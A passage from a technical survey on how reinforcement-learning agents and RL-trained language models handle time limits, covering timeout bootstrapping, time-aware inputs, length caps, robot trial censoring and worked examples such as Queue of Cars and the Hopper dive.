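The AIME 2024 gap alone is weak evidence, since sampling noise gives each score a standard deviation of about 0.7. The programming gap of 2.9 points is more convincing. The penalised model wrote more concisely and still scored higher on all four tests when the cap was doubled, so it had not just learned to fit its answers into 32,000 tokens.

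A likely explanation is that the two caps cut off different kinds of answers. A tight cap stops many answers that were going well, so the penalty is mostly noise, while a generous cap mainly catches rambling. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* supports the first point. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) fits the second, because most answers that exceeded 32,000 tokens in the small model it tested also exceeded 64,000.

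Results at 8,000 tokens conflict, though. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that about 40% of answers were cut off at first and tests several kinds of masking. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team decided against using masking.

Masking can also fail outright. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which many good answers hit the cap. Masking them discarded most of the training batch, the remaining answers in each group rarely differed in reward, and learning stalled without any visible error until a longer cap fixed the problem.

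In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a different problem with masking every cut-off answer. When they trained models to write code this way, performance rose quickly and then fell. They got better results by masking only a random share of the cut-off answers that were not already wrong or repetitive.

A hard limit can be a deliberate part of the task when the goal is short answers. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 to an answer that is both correct and under a length threshold, and 0 to everything else, so even a correct answer fails if it is too long.

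### Robot trials that run out of time

Robot tests commonly count a timeout as a failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), for example, defines failure as not completing the task within the horizon. This is a good definition if the deadline matters. A 60% success rate in one-minute trials is how often the robot finished within a minute, and it is misleading only if read as the robot's chance of ever finishing.

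Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, study this error, which they call truncation bias. They wanted to learn a value function from recorded trials labelled only "success" or "timed out". Many robots drop an object, pick it up and try again, so a timed-out trial may have been close to success.

The method assigns each state a value, from −1 at the goal up to 1 when success seems out of reach. A state k steps before success has a value of 1 − 2γᵏ, so with γ = 0.993, a state 100 steps away has a value of about 0.01. In the first stage, the method learns these values from successful trials alone. In the second, states in timed-out trials that resemble states from successful trials take on similar values, and these lower values spread back to earlier steps of the same trial. States in a timed-out trial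 that resembles no successful trial keep the pessimistic value of 1.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm placing a bowl on a plate, a simulated peg task, and towel folding by a person remotely operating a real arm. For successful stretches, they measured how often the estimated number of steps to the goal was within the length of the stretch. On the bowl task, this was true of 98% of frames with their method, 84% without the second stage, and 70% with Monte Carlo learning. On the towel task, the figures were 64%, 30% and 20%.

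The method did worse on timed-out trials. The test for these trials was whether it predicted that success would take longer than a standard number of steps, and on the bowl task it scored 92%, compared with 99.9% for Monte Carlo. Some of that gap reflects real errors, because the method can underestimate the time to success in a failing trial that looks like a successful one. But the test also treats every frame of a timed-out trial as far from success, which is close to the assumption the method was meant to correct. A correct prediction that a trial was seconds from success would therefore be scored as an error.

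When an operator ends a trial by hand, how to count it depends on why it was stopped. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark in which a robot arm moves objects between bins, treats timeouts and ordinary operator stops as "right-censored", meaning that the time to success is known only to exceed the time observed. Safety stops and lost items count as attempts that would never have succeeded. The standard statistical estimator for censored data can then use the unfinished attempts without guessing how they would have ended. However, it assumes that stopping is unrelated to the robot's chance of success, so an operator who stops trials that look hopeless will cause the estimator to overstate the robot's performance.

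*ACAP* (2026), a study of robots controlled by coding agents, scores time by a simpler rule. It counts a completed run as the time it took and an unsuccessful one as at least 30 minutes, so a robot cannot improve its average by giving up early.

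## Giving the agent the remaining time

For tasks with a real deadline, Pardo and colleagues gave PPO the remaining time as an extra input. This helps only if the value function also receives the remaining time and the training code treats the timeout as a real ending.

### What changes in the training code

The method makes three changes to ordinary training:

1. On every step, the code appends the remaining time, T − t, to the agent's observation. Pardo and colleagues scaled it to lie between −1 and 1. For example, 2(T − t)/T − 1 equals 1 at the start of an episode, 0 halfway through and −1 when time runs out.
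2. The value function receives the same number, so it can give one situation different values at different times.
3. At every ending, including a timeout, the future value is zero.

Writing v̂ for the learned value estimate, the target for the one-step update becomes

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at every ending} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s',\,T-t-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The estimate on the second line is for a state with one less step remaining than the state the agent has just left. The updates therefore work back from the deadline, much like backward induction, but they use experience instead of known rules. In the one-state task, with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the target with one step left is always 1. With two steps left it is 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, with three it is 2.97, and so on up to almost 100 at the start of a 1,000-step episode. Without the clock, the agent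 had a single estimate of about 91 for all 1,000 steps.

A neural network doesn't need a separate entry for each of those steps, because what it learns with 600 steps left largely carries over to 599. But it may also smooth over sudden changes. One step out of 1,000 moves the scaled clock by only 0.002, and in the Last Moment problem the best action changes within that interval.

Since the remaining time is just another input, the method also works for tasks whose rewards or rules change over time. Harada's 1997 algorithm could learn about many time steps at once, but Pardo and colleagues point out that this isn't possible when the rewards and rules depend on the time.

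The zero at the timeout is the easiest of the three changes to leave out by accident. Gymnasium's standard time-limit wrapper reports the timeout as a truncation, so a well-written algorithm will bootstrap there, using the estimated value of a state with no steps left. The agent never acts from such a state, so training never corrects that estimate. This does no harm in a table that starts at zero, but a neural network will extrapolate from nearby inputs. If it gives roughly the same value for no steps left as for one, then in the one-state task its estimates near the deadline will climb towards 100, the value with no time limit, even though the remaining time is part of its input.

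### Remaining time or elapsed time

If the time limit never changes, the elapsed time is enough, because the network can learn to infer the time left from it. Pardo and colleagues note that the agent could even count the steps itself. If the limit varies between episodes, the elapsed time is not enough, because after 50 steps there may be 50 left or 950. Pardo and colleagues always used the remaining time for this reason.

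Scaling the remaining time can make it ambiguous again. If the code divides the remaining time by each episode's limit, "half the time left" means 50 steps in one episode and 500 in another. When limits vary, dividing by a fixed number, such as the longest limit in use, is safer.

Several libraries have a wrapper that adds either elapsed or remaining time to the agent's observations. Gymnasium's *Observation Wrappers* page documents one for elapsed time. SB3 Contrib, a companion to the Stable-Baselines3 library, documents one for remaining time on its *Gym Wrappers* page. *Tonic* (Pardo, 2020), a paper on a reinforcement learning library by the first author of the 2018 study, also documents one for remaining time.

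| Wrapper | What it adds | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| TimeAwareObservation (Gymnasium) | Steps taken so far, either as a whole number or scaled from 0 to 1 | One line of the documentation describes the whole number as remaining steps, but the examples count up from 0 |
| TimeFeatureWrapper (SB3 Contrib) | Remaining time, scaled | It assumes 1,000 steps if the environment has no time-limit wrapper |
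| TimeFeature (Pardo) | Remaining time | Pardo recommends it whenever timeouts count as terminations |

The 1,000-step default could give an agent a badly wrong remaining time. If an environment without the standard wrapper ends each episode after 200 steps, the clock will show 80% of the time left when the episode ends. The agent can still learn what that reading means if the limit is fixed.

An agent that observes the remaining time can also learn to ignore everything else it observes. If every episode starts in the same state and the environment is deterministic, the time alone determines the best action, so the agent can replay a fixed sequence of actions. Pardo and colleagues see this as a benefit because such policies can be easier to learn. In SB3 Contrib, this counts as overfitting, and the library's wrapper has a test mode that holds the time input constant to detect it.

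Agents with a memory could in principle track time without these wrappers, but Pardo and colleagues argue that supplying the time is much simpler and makes it easier to diagnose what the agent has learned.

Evidence from language models also suggests that agents may fail to track the remaining time even when they could work it out. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiated a job offer within four to six minutes. The agents were told that each message used up time at a rate of 150 words per minute, so they could have estimated the time left from the transcript. They reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) when they were given only the total limit at the start, and in 97 of 300 (32%) when every message also came with the number of seconds left. The same model closed at least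 98% of deals when the limit was a number of turns, so bargaining skill wasn't the main obstacle.

These agents had no training on the task, so the experiment tests whether a model tracks time unprompted, not whether it could learn to. In follow-up tests, verbal cues of urgency sometimes worked better than the countdown, and repeating the original limit did not reliably help. Some software for running language-model agents now supplies a clock by default. *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that shows the model its elapsed and remaining time on every turn.

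### Queue of Cars

In the Last Moment problem, the agent has to change its behavior only once, on the final step. Pardo and colleagues designed Queue of Cars to show an agent adapting to the time left. The best action in that task depends on both the time and the distance remaining.

A car is stuck behind a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. On each step the agent can stay in the queue or overtake. Staying has a 50% chance of moving the car up a slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it up a slot, but a 10% chance of causing a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

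With unlimited time, staying in the queue always succeeds and takes 18 steps on average, while overtaking all the way succeeds about 35% of the time. With exactly nine steps left, overtaking all the way succeeds 13% of the time, compared with 0.2% for staying in the queue.

Backward induction gives the best policy between these extremes. (This assumes no discounting, and that the car keeps its place in the 10% of overtaking attempts that neither succeed nor crash.) One slot from the exit with one step left, the agent should overtake, since 80% beats 50%. With two steps left it should first try the queue and then overtake if it has to. That succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, while overtaking on both steps gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The same calculation for every distance gives these switching points:

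| Slots to the exit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake if this many steps are left, or fewer | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 |

The agent should start taking risks when it has about four steps or fewer left for every three slots. With fewer steps than slots, it can't reach the exit, so both actions have zero value.

Pardo and colleagues report that time-aware PPO learned to choose optimally as the remaining time fell. They show this in a heat map of how often the agent overtakes at each position and time, but don't give the switching points as numbers. PPO without the remaining time as an input could only learn a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position. The mixture varied with the random seed and was always suboptimal.

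Knowing the remaining time doesn't always improve the score much. An agent that can't see the time does best by always overtaking when it is one slot from the exit with two steps left. It then succeeds 88% of the time, two percentage points below the optimum.

### Nineteen simulated robots

Pardo and colleagues then compared PPO with and without the clock on 19 control tasks from the MuJoCo collection in OpenAI Gym, most of which involve simulated robots. The time limit was 1,000 steps in every task except Reacher, where a simulated arm has 50 steps to reach a target. Timeouts counted as endings for both agents. They trained each agent with γ = 0.99 and again with γ = 1, using 10 random seeds and the settings from the original PPO paper.

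At γ = 0.99, giving the agent the remaining time helped on several tasks, including Walker2d and Humanoid, where the time-unaware agent levelled off. The gap was larger at γ = 1, where the time-unaware agent often diverged. Agents were scored on the undiscounted sum of rewards, which is what an agent trains on at γ = 1, so a time-unaware agent cannot reliably train directly for its score.

The average benefit is harder to estimate because Pardo and colleagues present their results as learning curves rather than a table of final scores. They report that the time-aware agent did better on "multiple tasks", which is a weaker claim than doing better on all 19.

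The clock could have helped by giving the critic consistent targets, as with the accurate value curves on InvertedPendulum, or by letting the policy act differently near the end. Acting differently in the last few steps can add only a little to the total reward over 1,000 steps, so the critic probably accounts for most of the gain. Giving the clock to the critic but not to the policy would test this explanation.

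The closest thing to a replication comes from the same first author. For *Tonic*, Pardo trained three versions of PPO: one that treated timeouts as endings, one that did the same but saw the remaining time, and one that bootstrapped at timeouts. The evidence is again a set of curves. Pardo concluded that an agent needs to see the remaining time if timeouts count as endings, but does best if they don't count as endings.

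A small result from a very different method also suggests that information about time helps the agent. *TabQL* (2026) estimates Q-values with a model pre-trained on tabular data, which makes its predictions from stored examples. Adding the step number (elapsed time, not remaining time) to each example significantly improved performance in gridworlds with a time limit.

### The dive at the finish

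Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for every step it stays upright. If its body drops below 0.7 metres, it counts as fallen and the episode ends. Pardo and colleagues trained PPO on it with a time limit of T = 300. The time-aware agent hopped normally until just before the timeout, then threw itself forward in what they called a "photo finish". The robot would generally have fallen if the episode had continued.

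The best time to dive depends on how much reward the agent loses by falling. Suppose a dive lasts 20 steps, ends in a fall, and earns as much extra reward as five steps of ordinary hopping. If the agent dives with 200 steps left, it gains five steps' worth of reward and loses 180. If it dives with 20 steps left, it loses nothing, because the episode would have timed out at the moment of the fall anyway. With no discounting, the dive increases total reward only if it starts with fewer than 25 steps left.

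A dive like this is an end-of-episode shortcut, meaning behavior that increases reward only because the objective excludes everything after the timeout. The agent's objective was the reward over 300 steps, and lunging at the end increases that reward, so the dive is not a mistake. For a designer who wants the greatest distance in 300 steps, it is part of a good solution. Pardo and colleagues point out that the same policy is not viable if the robot is supposed to keep moving indefinitely, in which case the objective was the wrong choice. Whether the dive reveals anything about the agent's goals is a separate question.

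The time-unaware agent did not learn to dive because it can't distinguish step 280 from step 80, and a dive on step 80 would forfeit most of the episode. With γ = 1, its training became highly unstable, and it learned to balance on the spot, collecting at least the bonus for staying upright. This is probably because undiscounted returns are noisy for an agent without a clock. Hopping faster earns modestly more per step, which is hard to detect in that noise, while falling over loses a great deal of reward.

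These results are from 2018 and used early versions of the benchmark tasks. Pardo and colleagues still host videos of the learned behavior and recommend *Tonic* for anyone who wants to use their methods, but no one seems to have published an independent replication of the Hopper dive or Queue of Cars. The dive is easy to explain from the objective, though, so it would be more surprising if a well-trained time-aware agent did not find it.

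### When thinking uses up the clock

In all the robot tasks, the clock runs at the same speed whatever the agent does. In speed chess, though, a player who thinks longer has less time for the remaining moves. *Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent trains as if thinking took no time and then has to act in a setting where it does.

In the simplest experiment, each episode contains one task with a deadline of 0.3, 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds. The agent sees the deadline and the difficulty of the task, then picks one of five thinking modes, which take between 0.2 and 5 seconds. Slower modes are more accurate. With enough time, the fastest mode has a success rate of about 19% and the slowest about 77%, averaged over all difficulties. The agent receives a reward of 4 for success and −2 for a wrong answer or a timeout.

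Li and colleagues trained one Q-learning agent in an environment where thinking used up available time, and another where thinking took no time. They then tested both with thinking time counted. A second experiment had ten consecutive tasks with fixed deadlines, so thinking too long about one task could make the agent miss the next.

| Experiment | Thinking time in training | Mean return | Success | Timeouts | Use of slowest mode |
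|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | Counted | +0.80 | 46.7% | 0.0% | 21.2% |
| One task | Free | −1.03 | 16.1% | 79.0% | 93.6% |
| Ten tasks | Counted | +10.07 | 50.1% | 3.7% | 15.9% |
| Ten tasks | Free | −14.98 | 8.4% | 88.9% | 84.0% |

The agent whose thinking time was not counted during training nearly always chose the slowest mode. That mode takes 5 seconds, and four of the five possible deadlines are shorter, which explains a timeout rate close to 80%. The other agent did about as well as the best policy, which is to use the slowest mode that fits the deadline and would succeed about 47% of the time.

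Both single-task agents saw the deadline, so their inputs don't explain the difference between them. For the agent with free thinking, the deadline never affected the reward in training, so the agent had no incentive to learn to use it. Giving an agent an accurate clock is therefore not enough if running out of time doesn't affect its reward. Li and colleagues used only one training seed, which would normally be a serious weakness, but it matters less here because the result follows closely from the lengths of the deadlines.

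Learning to hurry also hurts performance when there is no need to hurry. When thinking took no time in the test either, the agent that had learned to ration its time earned only 0.77 on the single task, compared with 2.54 for the other agent.

In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to make a similar choice in timed versions of the board games Hex and Go. A separate program searches through possible moves, and each line of play it simulates uses one tick of the player's clock. The network receives the board position and the remaining time, and chooses how much to search before each move. They trained it with PPO on many different time budgets, so it could not have worked out the remaining time from elapsed time alone. With a budget of 300 ticks, it mostly chose the search that used the fewest ticks. With 4,100, it chose deeper searches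 much more often.

Averaged over five time budgets, the network had an expected score of 0.58 in Hex, where 0.5 is an even match. The best fixed amount of search scored 0.43. In Go, the figures were 0.59 and 0.51. A player that ran out of time in these games had to continue with instant moves. Muppidi and colleagues also tried a version of Hex in which running out of time lost the game immediately. This version was easier for the network because opponents that searched deeply often lost on time.

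For a language model, thinking time is roughly the number of tokens it writes. Li and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems with budgets of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The prompt expressed the budget as an instruction, from an urgent request for an immediate answer to an invitation to think carefully. The model earned a reward of 1 only if its answer was correct and within the budget. A second model trained on the same problems and instructions with a cap of 8,000 tokens, but its reward depended only on correctness.

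With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the first model gave a correct answer in time on 73% of problems and the second on 28%. The second was slightly more accurate when length was ignored (79% against 77%), so the models differed mainly in how often they met the deadline. With 8,000 tokens, the two were about equal, at 78% and 80%.

The first model also left most of its budget unused when the budget was generous. The paper reports two slightly different average lengths, both below 1,500 tokens when 8,000 were available. A reward that only penalizes lateness gives the model no direct reason to use spare time. *Timely Machine* (2026) adds one. During training, the prompt includes the time limit, and any attempt that exceeds it gets zero reward. A successful attempt within the limit earns a bonus that grows with the share of the time used. The reward is therefore highest exactly at the limit and drops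 to zero just past it.

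## Continuing the value estimate past a timeout

For tasks with no real deadline, such as endless walking, Pardo and colleagues recommend keeping the time limit in training and using partial-episode bootstrapping at each timeout. They note that training in short episodes is often more efficient than training without a limit, because the agent practices from many different situations. The agent doesn't need a clock as input, because the value it learns no longer depends on the time left.

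### The update rule

The target for the one-step update becomes

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a termination} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a timeout} \end{cases}$$

For a time-aware agent, a timeout gives a target of r alone. Here only an ending that belongs to the task does so. The rule works because the unlimited return splits into two parts at the timeout:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_{t:T}] + \gamma^{k}\,\mathbb{E}[v(S_T)]$$

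Here k is the number of steps left, and 𝔼 is the average over possible outcomes from s under the agent's policy. The first term is the reward the agent collects before the timeout. The second is the discounted value of S_T, the state in which the timeout ends the episode.

In the one-state task, with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the state is worth 100 when there is no time limit. With a short limit of T = 50, the discounted rewards from the first step of an episode add up to 39.5, and the last state's value adds 0.99⁵⁰ × 100, or 60.5. From the last step, the reward is 1 and the last state's discounted value is 99. The total is 100 from every step, so a single estimate can be right for the whole episode.

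If the timeout counts as an ending, one target in every 50 is 1 instead of 1 + 0.99V, and the estimate settles at about 34. With partial-episode bootstrapping, all 50 targets are 1 + 0.99V, so the estimate settles at 100, the solution to V = 1 + 0.99V.

The agent can learn a value of 100, even though no episode's total reward exceeds 50, because each update builds on the previous estimate. Suppose the estimate starts at 0, and each pass of training sets it to the average, over all 50 steps, of the discounted rewards up to the timeout plus the discounted estimate for the last state. The first pass gives 21.8, which is the average of the cut-off returns. The second gives 38.8, the third 52.2 and the tenth about 91.

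This depends on discounting. With γ = 1 and no natural ending, every pass would add another 25.5 and the estimate would grow forever.

Pardo and colleagues point out that the same rule applies to any ending imposed from outside the task, not only timeouts. For example, some training schemes start the agent near its goal and gradually move the start further away. In such a scheme, the algorithm could stop an episode as soon as the agent reaches a familiar state and use the value it has already learned for that state.

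### What changes in PPO

PPO usually blends advantage estimates of different lengths, a method called generalized advantage estimation (GAE). It first calculates an error for each step, then works backwards through the collected steps to add the errors up:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\,(1-d^{\text{term}}_t)\,V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,(1-d_t)\,A_{t+1}$$

Here r_t is the reward for the action taken at step t, d^term is 1 at a termination and 0 otherwise, and d is 1 when the episode ends for any reason. Older code used a single "done" signal in both lines. At a timeout, that signal correctly stopped the sum from running into the next episode, but it also wrongly removed the value of the last state.

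In *rl-triton*, a library of GPU routines for these calculations, Zehnder (2026) sets out how to treat each kind of boundary. PPO's collection window, the fixed number of steps between updates, creates one such boundary because it often closes in the middle of an episode without ending it.

| What follows the step | Does the next state's value count? | Does the sum continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Another step of the episode | Yes | Yes |
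| A termination | No | No |
| A timeout | Yes, for the state in which the episode stopped | No |
| The window closes mid-episode | Yes | There are no later steps to add |

Suppose the critic in the one-state task has correctly learned a value of 100. If the timeout counts as an ending, the error on the last step is 1 − 100 = −99. With bootstrapping, it is 1 + 99 − 100 = 0. The false error also spreads backwards, so with λ = 0.95, the action taken ten steps earlier gets an advantage of about −54, although nothing went wrong.

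Pardo and colleagues made this change by removing Gym's time-limit wrapper and altering the advantage calculation in an existing PPO program. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a shortcut by adding the critic's estimate of future reward to the last reward at a timeout. In the one-state task, this changes the last reward from 1 to 100. The rest of the program can then treat the timeout as an ordinary ending.

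A third method doesn't need the last state. Andrychowicz and colleagues set the advantage of the final step to zero and used the critic's current estimate as its own target, so that step neither improves nor harms the estimate. In the one-state task, the critic still learns a value of 100 from the other 49 steps.

### Short training, long tests

In the Two-Goal Gridworld, partial-episode bootstrapping led the agent to the larger goal from any distance. Pardo and colleagues then tested the method with PPO on three harder tasks, using γ = 0.99 and ten random seeds.

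Two of the tasks were Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged robot. The agent with bootstrapping trained in episodes of at most 300 steps, and test episodes lasted up to a million. Standard PPO, which treated timeouts as endings, trained with the 300-step limit and also with the default limit of 1,000. The bootstrapping agent did significantly better on both robots.

According to the paper's introduction, a Hopper agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. The section on the experiment gives the training limit as 300 steps, so the 200-step figure may come from a separate run or be a mistake. The time-aware Hopper agent dives at the end of an episode, so it would generally not have stayed upright much past step 300.

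The learning curves measure endurance less well than the million-step tests suggest, because they show the discounted sum of rewards. With γ = 0.99, a steady reward accumulates about 95% of its discounted total in the first 300 steps, so an agent that fell at step 400 would score nearly as well as one that never fell. The curves therefore mainly show that bootstrapping improved movement in the first few hundred steps. The only evidence for endurance is the statement about Hopper.

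The third task, Infinite Cube Pusher, has no natural ending. The agent controls a ball that pushes a cube across a walled floor. Each time the cube reaches a target, the agent earns a reward of 1 and the target moves to a random place. Partial progress earns nothing, so an agent trained in one endless episode could spend a long time in states far from any reward. During training, Pardo and colleagues reset the task every 50 steps, which is usually enough to reach one target. They tested the agent for 1,000 steps.

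The agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets, as one would expect from the rewards. Standard PPO gave no value to a push that was going well but ran out of time, or to being well placed for the next target, while the test rewarded both.

### Old timeouts in a replay buffer

Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from each one repeatedly. If timeouts are recorded as endings, those records become outdated because the agent times out in different states as it improves.

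Zhang and Sutton had shown in 2017 that a badly chosen buffer size can seriously slow learning. Pardo and colleagues repeated one of their experiments, in which an agent crosses a gridworld from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Each step has a penalty of 1, the time limit is 200 steps, and the agent uses tabular Q-learning with 10% random actions. (The text says there was no discounting, but the figure's caption gives γ = 0.99.)

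Averaged over 30 seeds, standard Q-learning got worse very quickly as the buffer grew. With bootstrapping at timeouts, the agent learned much faster and the buffer size made almost no difference.

The penalties suggest why old timeouts hurt learning so much in this task. Without discounting, a cell 30 steps from the goal should have a value of about −30. If an episode times out there and counts as ended, the target is −1, the same as for a cell next to the goal. Early in training, the agent wanders and times out all over the grid, so cells far from the goal get this wrong target too. A small buffer soon discards these timeouts, but a large one keeps replaying them long after the agent has stopped timing out.

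The error makes the agent overvalue timeouts here, because every reward is negative, and badly undervalue them in the walking tasks, where rewards are mostly positive.

### Later studies with long limits

Three later studies tested timeout handling with a limit of 1,000 steps, and they disagree about how much it matters.

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, found significant improvements from continuing the value estimate past a timeout. They trained simulated robots with TD3, an algorithm that learns Q-values from a replay buffer and trains a policy to choose actions with high Q-values, and they plotted the average of ten runs per experiment. The gains were largest for Ant, a four-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, which reach the time limit more often than the other robots. HalfCheetah's episodes all end in timeouts because it has no rule that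 ends an episode after a fall.

Rudin and colleagues used PPO to train a four-legged robot called ANYmal to walk, running thousands of simulated copies in episodes of 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps. They explain that the critic can learn to predict a fall from the robot's state but can't predict a timeout, because its input doesn't include the time. Bootstrapping at timeouts raised the total reward by roughly 10% to 20% on both flat and rough ground and greatly reduced the critic's error, though the robot could still learn to walk without it.

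Andrychowicz and colleagues found no effect, although their five robots included Ant and HalfCheetah. For each robot, they trained agents with 2,000 random combinations of timeout handling, discount factor, learning rate and number of times to repeat each action, using three seeds per combination, for a total of 30,000 agents.

The table compares these results with the 2018 ones. The third column shows the prediction from the one-state task for an agent that treats timeouts as endings, with γ = 0.99 and a correct value of 100.

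| Experiment | Time limit | One-state estimate | Reported effect of bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pardo and colleagues, Cube Pusher | 50 | 34 | Very large |
| Pardo and colleagues, Hopper and Walker2d | 300 | 75 | Large |
| Reda and colleagues, simulated robots | 1,000 | 91 | Significant, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah |
| Rudin and colleagues, ANYmal | 1,000 | 91 | About 10% to 20% more reward |
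| Andrychowicz and colleagues, five robots | 1,000 | 91 | None found |

Results with short limits fit the simple prediction well. The three studies with a 1,000-step limit disagree, and the length of the limit cannot explain why, since it was the same in all of them. The kind of robot doesn't explain it either, because Ant and HalfCheetah appear on both sides of the disagreement.

The amount of training may be part of the answer. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained each agent for one or two million steps, which allows at most 2,000 timeouts. A full run by Rudin and colleagues had about 147 million steps and could include over 140,000 timeouts, so a biased critic could harm learning for much longer. For Reda and colleagues, the replay buffer may have mattered more, since it replays each false ending many times.

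Andrychowicz and colleagues' analysis could also hide an effect. They compared the best agents with and without correct timeout handling, pooling results from four discount factors between 0.95 and 0.999. In the one-state task, the error is about 2% at γ = 0.95 but 50% at γ = 0.999. If the best agents mostly used lower discount factors, the comparison would barely show any harm at 0.999.

No study has varied these factors one at a time, so these explanations are guesses. For short PPO runs with long limits, the evidence from Andrychowicz and colleagues suggests that handling timeouts correctly makes little difference. But it needs only one extra value estimate per timeout, and none of these studies found that it made agents worse.

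### Resets in massively parallel training

GPU simulators can run thousands of copies of an environment at once, and each copy usually contributes only a short window of steps to each update. Rudin and colleagues used 24 steps from each of 4,096 robots, so one full episode spanned about 42 updates. They found that many PPO programs avoided the timeout problem by relying on the assumption that episodes never time out, or do so only on the last step of a window, which fails when windows are so short.

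Short windows cause another problem if all the copies start together. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that stacks cubes in episodes of 100 steps. With windows of 25 steps, the first update uses only steps 1 to 25, the next only steps 26 to 50, and so on. After four updates every copy times out and the cycle repeats. The agent can forget how to begin the task while it trains on the later steps.

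Their solution is to stagger the resets. Before training starts, they run some copies forward by 25 steps, some by 50 and some by 75, so that every update includes all parts of the episode. In a test with three seeds, the benefit depended on the length of the window:

| Steps per window | Final reward, all copies start together | Final reward, staggered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
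| 16 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Over ten seeds, staggering the resets also improved learning on several other manipulation tasks, but made no difference to a walking humanoid. Bharthulwar and colleagues think this is because humanoids fall at unpredictable times, which staggers their resets anyway.

Staggering the copies spreads their timeouts across updates. When all the copies start together, they time out in the same update, and any mistake in handling the timeouts affects every copy at once. Staggered timeouts still need bootstrapping, because treating them as endings gives the critic a wrong target.

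### Two other ways to handle a fixed end

Bootstrapping requires a critic whose estimates are accurate enough to use, and early in training there may not be one. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, faced this problem when they trained a critic before the main PPO run. They first trained a policy to imitate an expert, then recorded the policy's returns and fitted the critic to them. Returns cut off at the time limit would have been too low, so they let the recorded episodes run longer.

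The required length follows from the discount factor. If no reward is larger than r_max and the acceptable error is ε, the extended limit is

$$T_{\text{ext}} = T + \frac{\ln\left(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/r_{\max}\right)}{\ln\gamma}$$

rounded up to a whole step. For the one-state task with T = 50, an error of at most 1 requires 509 steps. That is ten times the original limit, but every return from the first 50 steps is then accurate without any help from the critic. Across 15 simulated tasks, the longer limit reduced the total number of steps needed to reach a target score by 10.4%.

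*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) changed the advantage estimate instead. GAE averages estimates made over different numbers of steps, and each extra step multiplies an estimate's weight by λ. Near a fixed end, the longest estimates don't exist, and the usual formula gives all their weight to the longest one available. With λ = 0.95 and ten steps left, that estimate gets 63% of the weight.

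Döring and colleagues rescaled the weights so that the available estimates keep their intended proportions, which cuts the share of the longest one to about 8%. With n steps left, the calculation becomes

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\frac{1-\lambda^{n-1}}{1-\lambda^{n}}\,A_{t+1}$$

This makes the estimate less noisy but more dependent on the critic.

They tested two versions on LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, with T = 1,000 and 20 seeds. The version that measured n from the time limit performed about the same as standard PPO. The version that measured n from the actual end of the episode, including landings and crashes, learned substantially faster. The gain therefore seems to come from the moments before landing, and correcting for the time limit itself seems to help little. The new weights also don't determine whether the last state's value should count at a timeout,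 so a program still has to handle that correctly on its own.

### Common errors

A program can get the correct rule wrong in several ways, and some of these errors are hard to spot because the agent still learns something. The numbers below are for the one-state task with γ = 0.99, where the correct value is 100.

| Error | Effect on the values | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A timeout counts as an ending | Too low: 34 with T = 50, 75 with T = 300 | The critic's error stays high, and its estimates rise if the time limit is longer |
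| The end of a collection window counts as an ending | Too low: about 20 with 24-step windows | The estimates rise if the windows are longer |
| The next episode's first state replaces the last state | Late states drift towards the value of a fresh start | Late values change when the starting states change |
| The advantage sum runs on through a reset | The last actions get credit or blame for the next episode | Advantages before a reset vary with rewards after it |
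| The last state's value counts twice | Too high, and possibly growing without limit | Estimates exceed the largest reward divided by 1 − γ |
| The agent has never acted from the last state | Arbitrary | Estimates differ between seeds, and the agent may fail soon after step T in longer tests |

Using the wrong state is an easy mistake because many environments reset automatically. When an episode ends, they return the first observation of the next episode. Suppose a robot has slipped and is about to fall, so its state has a value of about 5. If time runs out at that moment and the environment resets to a standing state with a value of 100, the target for the last step is close to 100. The agent then learns to underestimate how serious slipping is. This error has no effect in the one-state task, so a test environment needs starting states that differ clearly in value from later ones.

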